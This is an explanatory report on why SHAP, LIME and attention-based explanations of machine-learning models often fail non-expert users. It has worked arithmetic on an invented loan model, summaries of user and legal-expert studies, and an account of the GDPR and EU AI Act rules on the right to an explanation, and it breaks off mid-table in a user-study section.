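# Why feature-importance and attention explanations often fail non-expert users

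## What do feature-importance scores and attention weights show?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Much of it relies on two kinds of number, feature-importance scores and attention weights. A feature-importance score measures how much one input, such as an applicant's income, changed a system's output. An attention weight, which a language model computes while processing a text, sets how strongly the model draws on one piece of the text when it processes another. Developers display both as bar charts, coloured arrows, or sentences with some words shaded darker than others.

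Critics argue that these pictures suit the engineers who build the systems but are too complex for everyone else. To test that argument, we need to distinguish between whether people understand an explanation, whether they feel they understand it, and whether it helps them act well. The answers depend on what the scores and weights measure, and the arithmetic behind them is simple enough to do by hand.

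### Models, explanations and their readers

In machine learning, a model is a program that turns inputs into an output using rules that a computer has fitted to past data, rather than rules a programmer wrote. Each input, such as an income, a word or a region of an image, is called a feature. The output for one case is called a prediction even if it isn't about the future, so "this message is spam" and "risk of default: 80%" are both predictions.

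Some models need little explanation. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results to a baseline, so anyone who knows the multipliers can see what each feature contributed. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) places linear models, rule sets and decision trees at the interpretable end and deep neural networks at the opaque end. Researchers call opaque models black boxes because they produce predictions without showing how they reached them.

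A local explanation of a black-box model covers one prediction, such as why an applicant got a risk of 80%, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which features matter most across all applicants. The two can differ because a feature that matters a great deal on average may have played no part in a particular case.

Mumuni and Mumuni list developers, regulators, managers and end users as readers of these explanations. Their training matters more here than their job titles. AI practitioners build or study models and know how machine learning works. Non-experts lack that training and fall into two very different groups. Domain experts, such as physicians and loan officers, know the field in which the model is used, so a physician may notice that a model relies on a symptom that should be irrelevant. Lay users, such as patients and loan applicants, have no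 training in either machine learning or that field.

Short lists of scores were introduced partly because they were easier for lay people. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the explanation method LIME and wrote that practitioners may be able to read small Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another), while "laymen" may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. They also gave an example of how the scores help practitioners. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME traced some of its predictions to words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. The word is unrelated to either subject, so an engineer who sees it high on the list knows that the data need cleaning.

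### Computing a Shapley value

SHAP, a widely used method for scoring features, is based on game theory. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a sum that a group has earned together. In his solution, members join the group one at a time, and each receives the average amount by which their arrival raises the total, taken over every possible order of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies the same rule with features as the members and the prediction as the total.

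Take an invented loan model with two features, whose predicted risk of default is as follows:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 10% | 30% |
| Low income | 20% | 80% |

Each problem affects half of all applicants, independently of the other, so each cell of the table holds a quarter of them. The average prediction is (10 + 20 + 30 + 80) / 4 = 35%. SHAP starts from this average, called the base value, which is the prediction to expect when nothing is known about an applicant.

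For an applicant with both a low income and a missed payment, the model predicts an 80% risk, 45 points above the base value. The task is to divide those 45 points between the two features, but there is no obvious way to do it because the effect of low income depends on the payment record. Low income raises the risk by 10 points for someone with a clean record and by 50 for someone who has missed a payment.

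Shapley's rule needs two more averages. If only the low income is known, half of such applicants have also missed a payment and half have not, so the average prediction is (20 + 80) / 2 = 50%. If only the missed payment is known, the average is (30 + 80) / 2 = 55%. With two features there are two orders in which to add them:

| Order | Low income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Low income first | 50 − 35 = +15 | 80 − 50 = +30 |
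| Missed payment first | 80 − 55 = +25 | 55 − 35 = +20 |
| Average over both orders | +20 | +25 |

The bottom row holds the Shapley values. Low income scores +20 points and the missed payment +25, and 35 + 20 + 25 = 80. For N features the general rule is:

score of a feature = (1 / N!) × the sum, over all N! orders, of (average prediction once the feature is known − average prediction just before)

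Here N! is the number of possible orders, which is 2 for two features and 3,628,800 for ten. Even with shortcuts that group orders together, exact computation soon becomes impractical for most kinds of model, so SHAP estimates the values instead.

Lundberg and Lee had a mathematical reason for the averaging. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values meet three conditions they set. First, the scores must add up to the prediction, a property they named local accuracy. Second, a feature that is absent from the input must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall.

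### How SHAP and LIME present scores

Repeating the calculation for the other applicants gives a full set of scores, in percentage points:

| Applicant | Predicted risk | Score for income | Score for payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | −10 | −15 |
| Low income only | 20% | +10 | −25 |
| Missed payment only | 30% | −20 | +15 |
| Both problems | 80% | +20 | +25 |

A force plot displays one row of such a table. According to the SHAP documentation, it is a horizontal band that runs from the base value to the prediction, with features that push the prediction up in red and features that push it down in blue. For the applicant with both problems, two red segments of 20 and 25 points lead from 35% to 80%. For the applicant with low income only, a red segment of 10 points meets a blue one of 25. By default, the plot leaves a feature unlabelled if its score is less than 5%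 of the total size of all the scores, according to SHAP's reference page for the force plot. The loan example uses probabilities, but the same page mentions that many classifiers compute their output in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A risk of 80% then appears as about 1.39 unless the developer chooses an option that labels the axis in probabilities.

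A bar plot gives a global summary by dropping the plus and minus signs and averaging each column. Income averages (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15 points, and the payment record averages (15 + 25 + 15 + 25) / 4 = 20. Each bar shows how far a feature moves predictions on average, but not in which direction.

The beeswarm plot shows the individual scores that the bar plot averages. Each feature has a row, and each applicant is a dot on that row, placed by score. The income row for the loan model would have clusters of dots at −20, −10, +10 and +20. Colour marks the feature's value, with red for high and blue for low, so the low incomes would be blue dots on the right. (In a force plot, red marks a push upwards instead.) The official guide to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* uses data on whether American adults earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. Age is the most important feature on average in that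 example, and the blue dots for young people lie on the side of lower predictions. The plot shows ten features unless the developer asks for more, and it ranks them by the same average as the bar plot. The guide points out that this ranking favours features with a broad, moderate effect over features that have a large effect for a few people.

LIME instead makes many altered copies of a case by randomly removing parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses that model's multipliers as the explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. In the loan model, where removing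 a problem means treating it as absent, a fit that weights all four cases equally gives low income 30 points and the missed payment 40. Those figures approach 50 and 60 as the fit gives more weight to cases close to the applicant with both problems. Neither pair matches SHAP's 20 and 25, because LIME's multipliers measure the difference from a case without the problem, while SHAP's scores measure the difference from the average applicant. LIME's figures also need not add up to the prediction. The equally weighted fit puts this applicant at 70%, not 80%. Lundberg and Lee objected to this kind of mismatch and blamed LIME's rule-of-thumb choice of weights. A second run can also draw different random copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts this sampling among the sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation.

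### Attention weights

SHAP and LIME need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work with almost any model. Attention weights come from inside the model, and only models that use attention have them. The main example is the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that it revises in a series of layers. Attention is the step at which one token's vector takes in information from the others. For each token the model computes three further vectors, with the names query, key and value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the first draws on the second, and the value is the content that passes between them. In one line:

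Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their entries pairwise and adding the results. Dividing by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key, keeps these sums from growing too large when keys have many entries. Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

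Suppose the text is "payment arrived late", with one token per word, and the model is processing "late". Vaswani and colleagues used keys of length 64, so the divisor is 8, the square root of 64. If comparing the query for "late" with the three keys gives 16, 8 and 0, dividing by 8 gives raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Raw score | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment | 2 | 7.39 | 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67 |
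| arrived | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 / 11.11 ≈ 0.24 |
| late | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 11.11 ≈ 0.09 |

The output for "late" is therefore 0.67 times the value vector of "payment", plus 0.24 times that of "arrived", plus 0.09 times its own. Models that write text one token at a time also set the raw score of every token after the current one to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. In such a model, the output for "payment", the first token, is 1 times its own value vector.

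Researchers have treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that attention might make models more interpretable, as a side benefit. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) treats attention-based explanation as its own category, in which the explanation is the set of attention values, one for each word. Researchers have long disputed whether these weights should count as explanations.

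### From 144 maps to one highlighted text

A set of attention weights for a text forms a square table, or attention map, with a row for each token the model is processing and a column for each token it draws on. A transformer produces many of these maps, because each layer contains several attention heads that run the same calculation in parallel with different learned queries, keys and values. The base version of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single text. For a passage of 128 tokens, each map holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights, and the whole set holds about 2.4 million.

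Attention maps vary between heads in the same model. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, while some heads in the lower layers spread their weight so thinly that no word received more than about a tenth. In further tests on newspaper text, one head linked direct objects to their verbs 87% of the time, and another linked words such as "the" to their nouns 94% of the time. *Interpretable Multi-Head Self-Attention model for Sarcasm Detection in social media* (2021) reports similar variety in a sarcasm detector with 5 layers of 8 heads, where the words with the most attention differed from head to head and from layer to layer.

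Researchers can inspect all the attention maps at once. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) presents a tool that shows the maps as a grid of thumbnails, with layers as rows and heads as columns. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it. For other audiences, developers usually reduce the maps to a single highlighted text, making a choice at each step.

The developer first has to choose the token whose attention the picture will show. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which studies how language models combine facts from several documents, uses the first token of the model's answer. The developer then averages the weights over the heads, the layers or both. For one of its displays, the same paper averages over layers 1 to 26, omitting layer 0 and the last few because they do specialised work at the input and output ends. Next, the developer has to combine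 word fragments back into whole words. Clark and colleagues added up the weights that a split word's fragments received. Last, the developer assigns colours, typically a deeper red for a higher weight.

Averaging attention weights across heads can produce a pattern that none of the heads has. Suppose one head gives "payment", "arrived" and "late" weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a second head gives them 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The average is 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38, which is almost even, although each head put most of its weight on one word. The pattern also depends on which layers are included. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) compares heatmaps from a model's first layer, its second layer and the average of both. The first layer alone gave the sparsest heatmap and the clearest match with grammatical roles, but the paper's main results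 use the average.

### What each number leaves out

The +20 for low income is the average rise in predicted risk when the low income becomes known, taken over both orders. It is easy to misread as the amount the risk would fall if the applicant earned more. With an adequate income and the same missed payment, the predicted risk would drop from 80% to 30%, a fall of 50 points. The two problems also raise the risk far more together than separately. Shapley's rule splits this extra risk between them, so a reader who sees only +20 and +25 cannot recover it.

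The score also depends on the comparison group, which a force plot shows only as one number, the base value. Suppose the bank used the same model for the same applicant, but compared the applicant only with others who had missed a payment. The base value would be 55%, low income would score +25, and the missed payment would score 0 because everyone in the group had missed one.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, identified two further things that the scores depend on. One is how the calculation handles features it treats as unknown. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with plausible values, drawn either from applicants in general or only from applicants who share the known facts. Both methods give the same result in the loan example because its two problems are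 independent. If 80% of low-income applicants had also missed a payment, and half of all applicants still had, knowing only the low income would give an average prediction of 50% by the first method and 68% by the second. Drawing from all applicants can also create combinations that never occur in reality and on which the model was not trained.

The scores also depend on which features are included. Suppose the bank's data contain a second column that always duplicates the missed payment. By the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for such a case, low income now scores about +21.7, and the two payment columns score about +11.7 each. Low income has moved from second place to first, though no prediction has changed. Whichever features are included, a high score for income means that the model's output depends on income, which is not evidence that low income causes default.

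Readers can't tell from an attention weight alone how much a token contributed to the result, or in which direction. The 0.67 for "payment" is the multiplier on that token's value vector, at one head in one layer, and doesn't show what the vector contains. If the value vectors were single numbers, 1 for "payment" and 10 for "arrived", then "payment" would contribute 0.67 to the result and "arrived" 2.4, despite its smaller weight. A SHAP score has a sign that shows whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Attention weights are never negative, so a heavily shaded word may have counted for or against the model's answer.

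In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention goes to a special marker that separates passages. They suspect that heads put weight there when their usual pattern does not apply. A display that shades only words omits that share. Attention maps also omit what happens between attention steps, when a separate network in each layer transforms each token's vector independently. The averaged highlighting is even further from the computation, because it uses a weight of 0.38 that the model never applied. That figure is the average of the weights by which the model multiplied value vectors, 0.67 in one head and 0.09 in another.

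## What does a non-expert need from an explanation?

A rejected loan applicant who sees "low income +20, missed payment +25" may want to know whether the bank has its facts right, whether the decision was lawful, or what would get the next application approved. A loan officer who sees the same numbers has to decide whether to overrule the model. The numbers show how 45 percentage points divide between two features, which is not what either person needs to know. The case against feature-importance scores and attention weights starts from this mismatch between what users need and what the explanation provides.

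### The argument and four diagnoses

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People ask for an explanation because they want to do something with it, such as correct an error, contest a decision or judge whether to take advice.
2. Scores and weights describe a prediction in the model's terms, as points above a base value or as multipliers on vectors.
3. Non-experts cannot translate those terms into the terms of their own purpose.
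4. The explanation therefore fails its purpose.

Premise 2 follows from how SHAP and attention work, and premise 1 is hard to dispute for anyone with a decision to make. Premise 3 is an empirical claim that only tests on people can settle. It also isn't enough to support the conclusion, because understanding an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding it useful. An applicant who has never missed a payment can see from the label "missed payment" that the bank's records are wrong, without knowing what +25 means. Another applicant might understand Shapley values perfectly and still not learn what to change.

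People who agree that these explanations fail non-experts often disagree about why. They have proposed four reasons, and different evidence would support each one.

| Diagnosis | In the loan example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The reader can't tell what the +20 is measured from | People make fewer mistakes after training, or with a plainer display |
| Answers the wrong question | The reader understands the +20 but wanted to know what would have led to approval | People read the scores correctly and act no better |
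| Looks simpler than the model | The reader concludes that an adequate income would cut the risk by 20 points, when it would cut it by 50 | People feel sure that they understand the model, then fail questions with known answers |
| Unfaithful | LIME's equally weighted fit implies a risk of 70%, when the model computed 80% | The explanation disagrees with the model in tests that involve no readers |

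It matters which fault a chart has because different faults need different repairs. Developers should remove detail from a chart that is too complex, but doing so makes things worse if the chart looks simpler than the model. A chart that answers the wrong question needs different content, however well designed it is. An unfaithful explanation misleads engineers too, so it isn't evidence that these methods suit only engineers. A single chart can have all four faults.

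### Researchers as their own audience

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made the complaint early and bluntly in *Explainable AI*, arguing that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. They borrowed the idea from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had argued that programs are hard to use because programmers design them for people like themselves. They expected explanations to fail "in many cases" if the people who understood the models best also decided what counted as a good explanation.

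Their evidence was a quick scan of 23 papers that researchers had recommended for a 2017 workshop on the subject. They set aside one survey from cognitive science and five off-topic papers, which left 17. Eleven of those cited no research on how people explain things, four cited some, and only one built its method on such research. They could not classify the last. Fourteen of the papers presented something that could be evaluated, and four of those 14 used data on human behaviour to evaluate it.

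Miller and colleagues called the scan illustrative, and it measures what researchers cited, not whether their explanations work. The paper that introduced LIME scored zero for its use of social science, although it included several experiments with people. Still, the neglect of users was not limited to one workshop. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites two later surveys, one of counterfactual methods and one of the whole field, in which only about a fifth of explanation methods had been evaluated with users.

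### Contrast, selection and conversation

Research on how people explain things to each other might be a better guide to what non-experts need than researchers' intuitions. Tim Miller reviewed that research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019). Three of its findings have become a common standard for judging AI explanations: everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

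An explanation is contrastive when it answers "Why P rather than Q?", even if the person asking only says "Why P?". The unstated alternative Q is called the foil. Miller and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who opens a window "because he was hot". That answer is useless to someone who wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies the point to an image classifier. If someone asks why the model classified a bird as one species rather than as a magpie, listing the beak, feathers, wings and feet doesn't help, because magpies have those too.

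SHAP scores compare an applicant with the average applicant, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know why they were rejected rather than approved. Suppose the bank rejects anyone whose predicted risk is 50% or more, and the model predicts 80% for the applicant with both a low income and a missed payment. Subtracting the SHAP score for low income leaves 60%, and subtracting the score for the missed payment instead leaves 55%, so neither change alone seems to be enough for approval. In fact either would be enough, because the model predicts a risk of 30% without the low income and 20% without the missed payment.

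A developer can bring the contrast closer to the applicant's question by computing the scores against approved applicants only. The base value is then 20%, and the scores become about +26.7 for low income and +33.3 for the missed payment. But subtracting the income bar leaves 53%, which is still a rejection. The developer also has to guess which foil the reader has in mind. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) distinguishes comparisons with another person's outcome, with one's own past and with a hypothetical alternative. "Why was I rejected when my neighbour was approved?" and "Why was I rejected when you approved me last year?" need different answers, but a standard bar chart looks the same for both.

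The bar chart does best at selection. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes and, according to the research that Miller and colleagues summarise, favour those that are abnormal, controllable or close to the event. A bar chart can stop after the first few features, but it ranks them by the size of their contribution, so a feature that nobody can change, such as age, may come first. Shortening the list also means that the bars no longer add up to the prediction, unless the developer combines the remaining features into one bar.

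The social criterion is the hardest for a chart to meet. When people explain things in conversation, they adapt what they say to what they think the listener already believes. They try to say only what is true, relevant and necessary, and the listener can ask follow-up questions. A chart shows the same bars to an accountant and to a teenager applying for a first credit card, and it can't answer a reader who doesn't know what "base value" means. A loan officer could use the chart in a conversation, but the explanation would then come from the officer.

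So a SHAP bar chart offers a contrast, though often the wrong one, selects features by a rule that people don't use, and doesn't let the user ask follow-up questions. How much these failings matter depends on how far the criteria can be trusted, since they describe what people offer and accept as explanations, and people accept some bad ones. Miller and colleagues report that people judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by the probability that the cited cause is true, and that they disproportionately prefer simple explanations to more likely ones. An explanation designed around these preferences could easily raise perceived understanding (how well people say they understand) without improving objective understanding (how well they answer questions with known answers). Miller's criteria are therefore good evidence that charts answer the wrong question, but an explanation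 can meet them and still make the model seem simpler than it is.

### What users of AI products ask

A more direct way to find out what people want to know is to collect their questions. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about the people who used their products, which included tools for doctors and supply-chain managers. The researchers started with nine categories of question that explanation methods could in principle address and matched methods to each category, with feature scores covering two of the nine.

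| Category | What the user wants to know | Do feature scores address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the model learn from? | No |
| Output | What does the result mean, and how can I use it? | No |
| Performance | How accurate is the model, and where does it fail? | No |
| How | How does the model work overall? | Yes, global scores |
| Why | Why did this case get this prediction? | Yes, local scores |
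| Why not | Why didn't it get the result I expected? | No |
| What if | What would the model predict if this input changed? | No |
| How to be that | What would have to change to get a different result? | No |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | No |

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers dropped 22 of the others as specific to one product. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change over time, what a term meant and what had happened to other users. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, later built on this approach with a design procedure in which a team collects its users' questions before choosing an explanation method.

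Feature scores cover two of the nine question categories, but that count gives rare and common questions equal weight. The designers often ranked understanding a particular decision as the top need, and questions of that kind came up for every product. They did not rank hypothetical questions ("What if" and the two "How to" categories) high, and mentioned only three such questions from users. They repeatedly ranked performance last, especially for users without a background in AI. Even under "How", many people just asked which features mattered most or whether the model used a certain feature, both of which a bar chart can show.

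The best argument for local scores is that most people want to know why they got a particular result, and a local score names the inputs responsible. For some purposes, the names are enough. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed to know the reason for a predicted delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. A supply-chain manager who sees "weather" at the top of the list has the information the job requires and can ignore the number beside it. If many purposes are like this one, premise 3 of the argument is true but often harmless, because readers can't make the translation but don't need it.

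To save time, the interviewers had put "Why" and "Why not" on a single card, so the card's high ranking doesn't show which of the two people wanted. Other remarks in the interviews suggest it was "Why not". The designers said that users ask for reasons mainly when they had expected a different result, and several complained that the available methods could not address the result users had expected. One had tried LIME on a model that predicts clothing sales. LIME could show that the model predicted poor sales for a pair of jeans because they were boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have done better. Another designer found that highlighting keywords made a model's errors more confusing, because the keywords didn't explain why it had gone wrong.

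The low ranking of hypothetical questions is also weak evidence. Few commercial products at the time offered explanations that answered such questions, and Liao and colleagues note that people may start asking for a kind of explanation once they know it exists. The whole study relies on designers at one company, who reported what their users wanted. Many of those users were professionals, and none of the interviewees was a rejected loan applicant.

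### What the law requires

Lawmakers and courts have had to decide what purpose an explanation serves when a decision affects someone's life. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12(1) requires the company to provide it concisely, intelligibly and in plain language.

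The main ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court held that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had already met its obligation. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court listed what the agency should hand over, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a year's worth of scores computed by the same rule.

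On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice took a different view of what CK needed, holding that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest an automated decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the system is. If it objects that this information includes trade secrets, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court also found that Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access was incompatible with the GDPR.

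The ruling did not deal with SHAP and should not be read as approving or banning it, but its tests correspond quite closely to three of the four diagnoses. A chart that an ordinary customer can't follow is not intelligible, one that gives no basis for a challenge does not serve its purpose, and an unfaithful one does not describe what the company actually applied. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Shapley values don't supply, as the subtraction example shows. The court did not make such an explanation compulsory, and it left the national court to decide whether one would be enough in CK's case.

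The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 that were still under negotiation when the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right. A person who believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask whoever used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses individuals' creditworthiness. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR's right does not. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

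It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right in Article 86 yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the EU did not postpone apply from that day. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not amend Article 86, so, read literally, the right already applies. But the right depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which the regulation postponed to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses. Most systems already on the market by that date will also stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

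American law requires less but is more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons or explain how to get those reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons and doesn't let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It also lets the lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how it counted against the applicant. The duty to give reasons is still in force, and because it is in the statute, a federal agency can't abolish it by withdrawing guidance about algorithms.

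A lender could come close to this standard by listing the features with the highest SHAP scores. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons in a points-based system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. SHAP usually compares an applicant with the average applicant, but the foil a rejected person has in mind is closer to someone who only just passed. US law thus treats a short list of causes as an adequate answer to "Why?" and does not require the lender to answer "What should I change?".

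### Legal experts judge SHAP against the GDPR

State and colleagues asked specialists in law and AI whether common explanation methods would meet the GDPR's requirements. They approached about 30 experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Each expert played a bank's legal adviser. The bank rejected applicants if its model gave them a risk score of 0.5 or higher. The model was trained on German credit data and was right for about 82% of test cases.

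Every expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations, each with a short description. One local explanation was a pair of SHAP charts. Another, from a method called DiCE, was a table of similar applicants whom the model would have treated differently. The third, from a method called LORE, was a pair of rules, one for the decision and one for the opposite decision. The experts then rated several statements about each explanation.

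| Explanation (number of experts) | Clear to an average person? | Enough to understand the reasons? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check lawfulness and fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP (9) | Mostly no | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP (8) | Evenly split | No, by a small majority | Evenly split | Clearly no |
| DiCE (6) | Mostly no | No agreement | Yes, by a small majority | No |
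| LORE (4) | Evenly split | No | No or unsure | Opinions varied |

State and colleagues concluded that they could not call any of the methods compliant. The experts' comments on SHAP were often about legibility. One said that a user would need training to interpret the global chart, another found the local charts "too difficult for me", and several asked for plain text instead of a plot or alongside it. Global SHAP did worst, mainly because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. It made no difference to the experts whether the model had been right or wrong about the applicant.

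The experts rated DiCE's tables as less clear to an average person than local SHAP, but more useful for contesting a decision. If they are right, complexity and irrelevance are different faults, and a developer could fix one while making the other worse. One expert who saw the local SHAP charts said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they at least know where to ask further questions.

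In two of the interviews, experts asked for a justification, meaning an argument that the bank was entitled to decide as it did. None of the four methods provides one. A SHAP score shows that the model relied on a feature, but not whether the bank should have relied on it, which is the main question for someone who suspects discrimination.

With four to nine experts per method, small majorities here reflect a difference of one or two people. State and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. The column on the average person needs the most caution because specialists in AI law filled it in by imagining a bank customer, and no bank customers took part.

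## Can non-experts read feature-importance scores correctly?

The legal experts had to imagine how a bank customer would read a SHAP chart. Other researchers have shown feature-importance scores to people with little or no training in machine learning and asked them questions with known answers. Most people can tell which feature matters most, but far fewer know what they can conclude from its score. Those who draw a wrong conclusion are often more confident than those who decline to draw one.

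### Three ways to misread a score

For the earlier applicant with a low income and a missed payment, the bank's chart shows a base value of 35%, +20 for low income, +25 for the missed payment, and a predicted risk of 80%. Anyone can check that the numbers add up, but they are still easy to misread in three ways.

One mistake is to read a score as the effect of a change, such as taking the +20 to mean that an adequate income would cut the risk by 20 points, when it would cut it by 50. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, this reading gets even the direction wrong. Their model has a single feature, x, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Because 2 is the model's highest output, raising x further lowers the output, to 1 at x = 2, yet a reader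 could take a positive score for an above-average value as a reason to raise x.

Another mistake is to read a score as an absolute amount. Low income accounts for 20 of the 45 points by which this applicant's risk exceeds the average, not 20 of the full 80. The other 35 points are the average itself and aren't attributed to any feature. An adequate income gets a score of −20 for an applicant who has missed a payment, which may look like credit for an unusually good income, but half of all applicants have an adequate income. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no real case whose prediction equals the average, or base value. This is true of the loan model, which only predicts 10%, 20%, 30% or 80%, so the chart compares every applicant with a 35% risk that no applicant has.

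The remaining mistake is to read a score as a general rule. Low income scores +20 for this applicant but only +10 for one with a clean payment record, because the model rates low income combined with a poor payment record as much worse than either alone.

A single wrong forecast can combine all three. Suppose a loan officer has seen only this explanation and wants to predict the risk for someone with a low income and a clean record. Adding low income's 20 points to the base value gives 55%. Subtracting the record's 25 points from the original 80% also gives 55%, so the two calculations seem to confirm each other. The arithmetic is correct, but the model predicts 20%, because a clean record scores −25 rather than 0 and low income scores +10 rather than +20. The bank's cut-off is 50%, so the officer expects the model to reject an applicant it would approve.

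### Learning a model from a table of Shapley values

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues gave people a forecasting task much like the loan officer's. Participants acted as private lenders on a fictional website where individuals borrow from one another. A model made of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, including credit history and number of dependants.

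The researchers thought SHAP's own plots were too dense for this audience, so they built a spreadsheet-like table of 16 loan requests, one per row. Each cell was red if that value pushed the predicted risk up from the 32% average and blue if it pushed the risk down. Stronger colours meant larger effects. Pointing at a cell showed the number, such as a 7-point reduction for having three or more dependants. Participants could also load a new set of requests, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted. The test was fairly generous because they could try out any change they were curious about.

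Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107, recruited as graduates through a crowdsourcing site, worked online without supervision. Most participants said they had no practical knowledge of AI, although 25 of the online group reported some. Both groups rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 1 meant they could name the features and what the model predicts, 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they understood the effect of individual values and how they interact.

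| When participants rated themselves | Moderated group (40) | Online group (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

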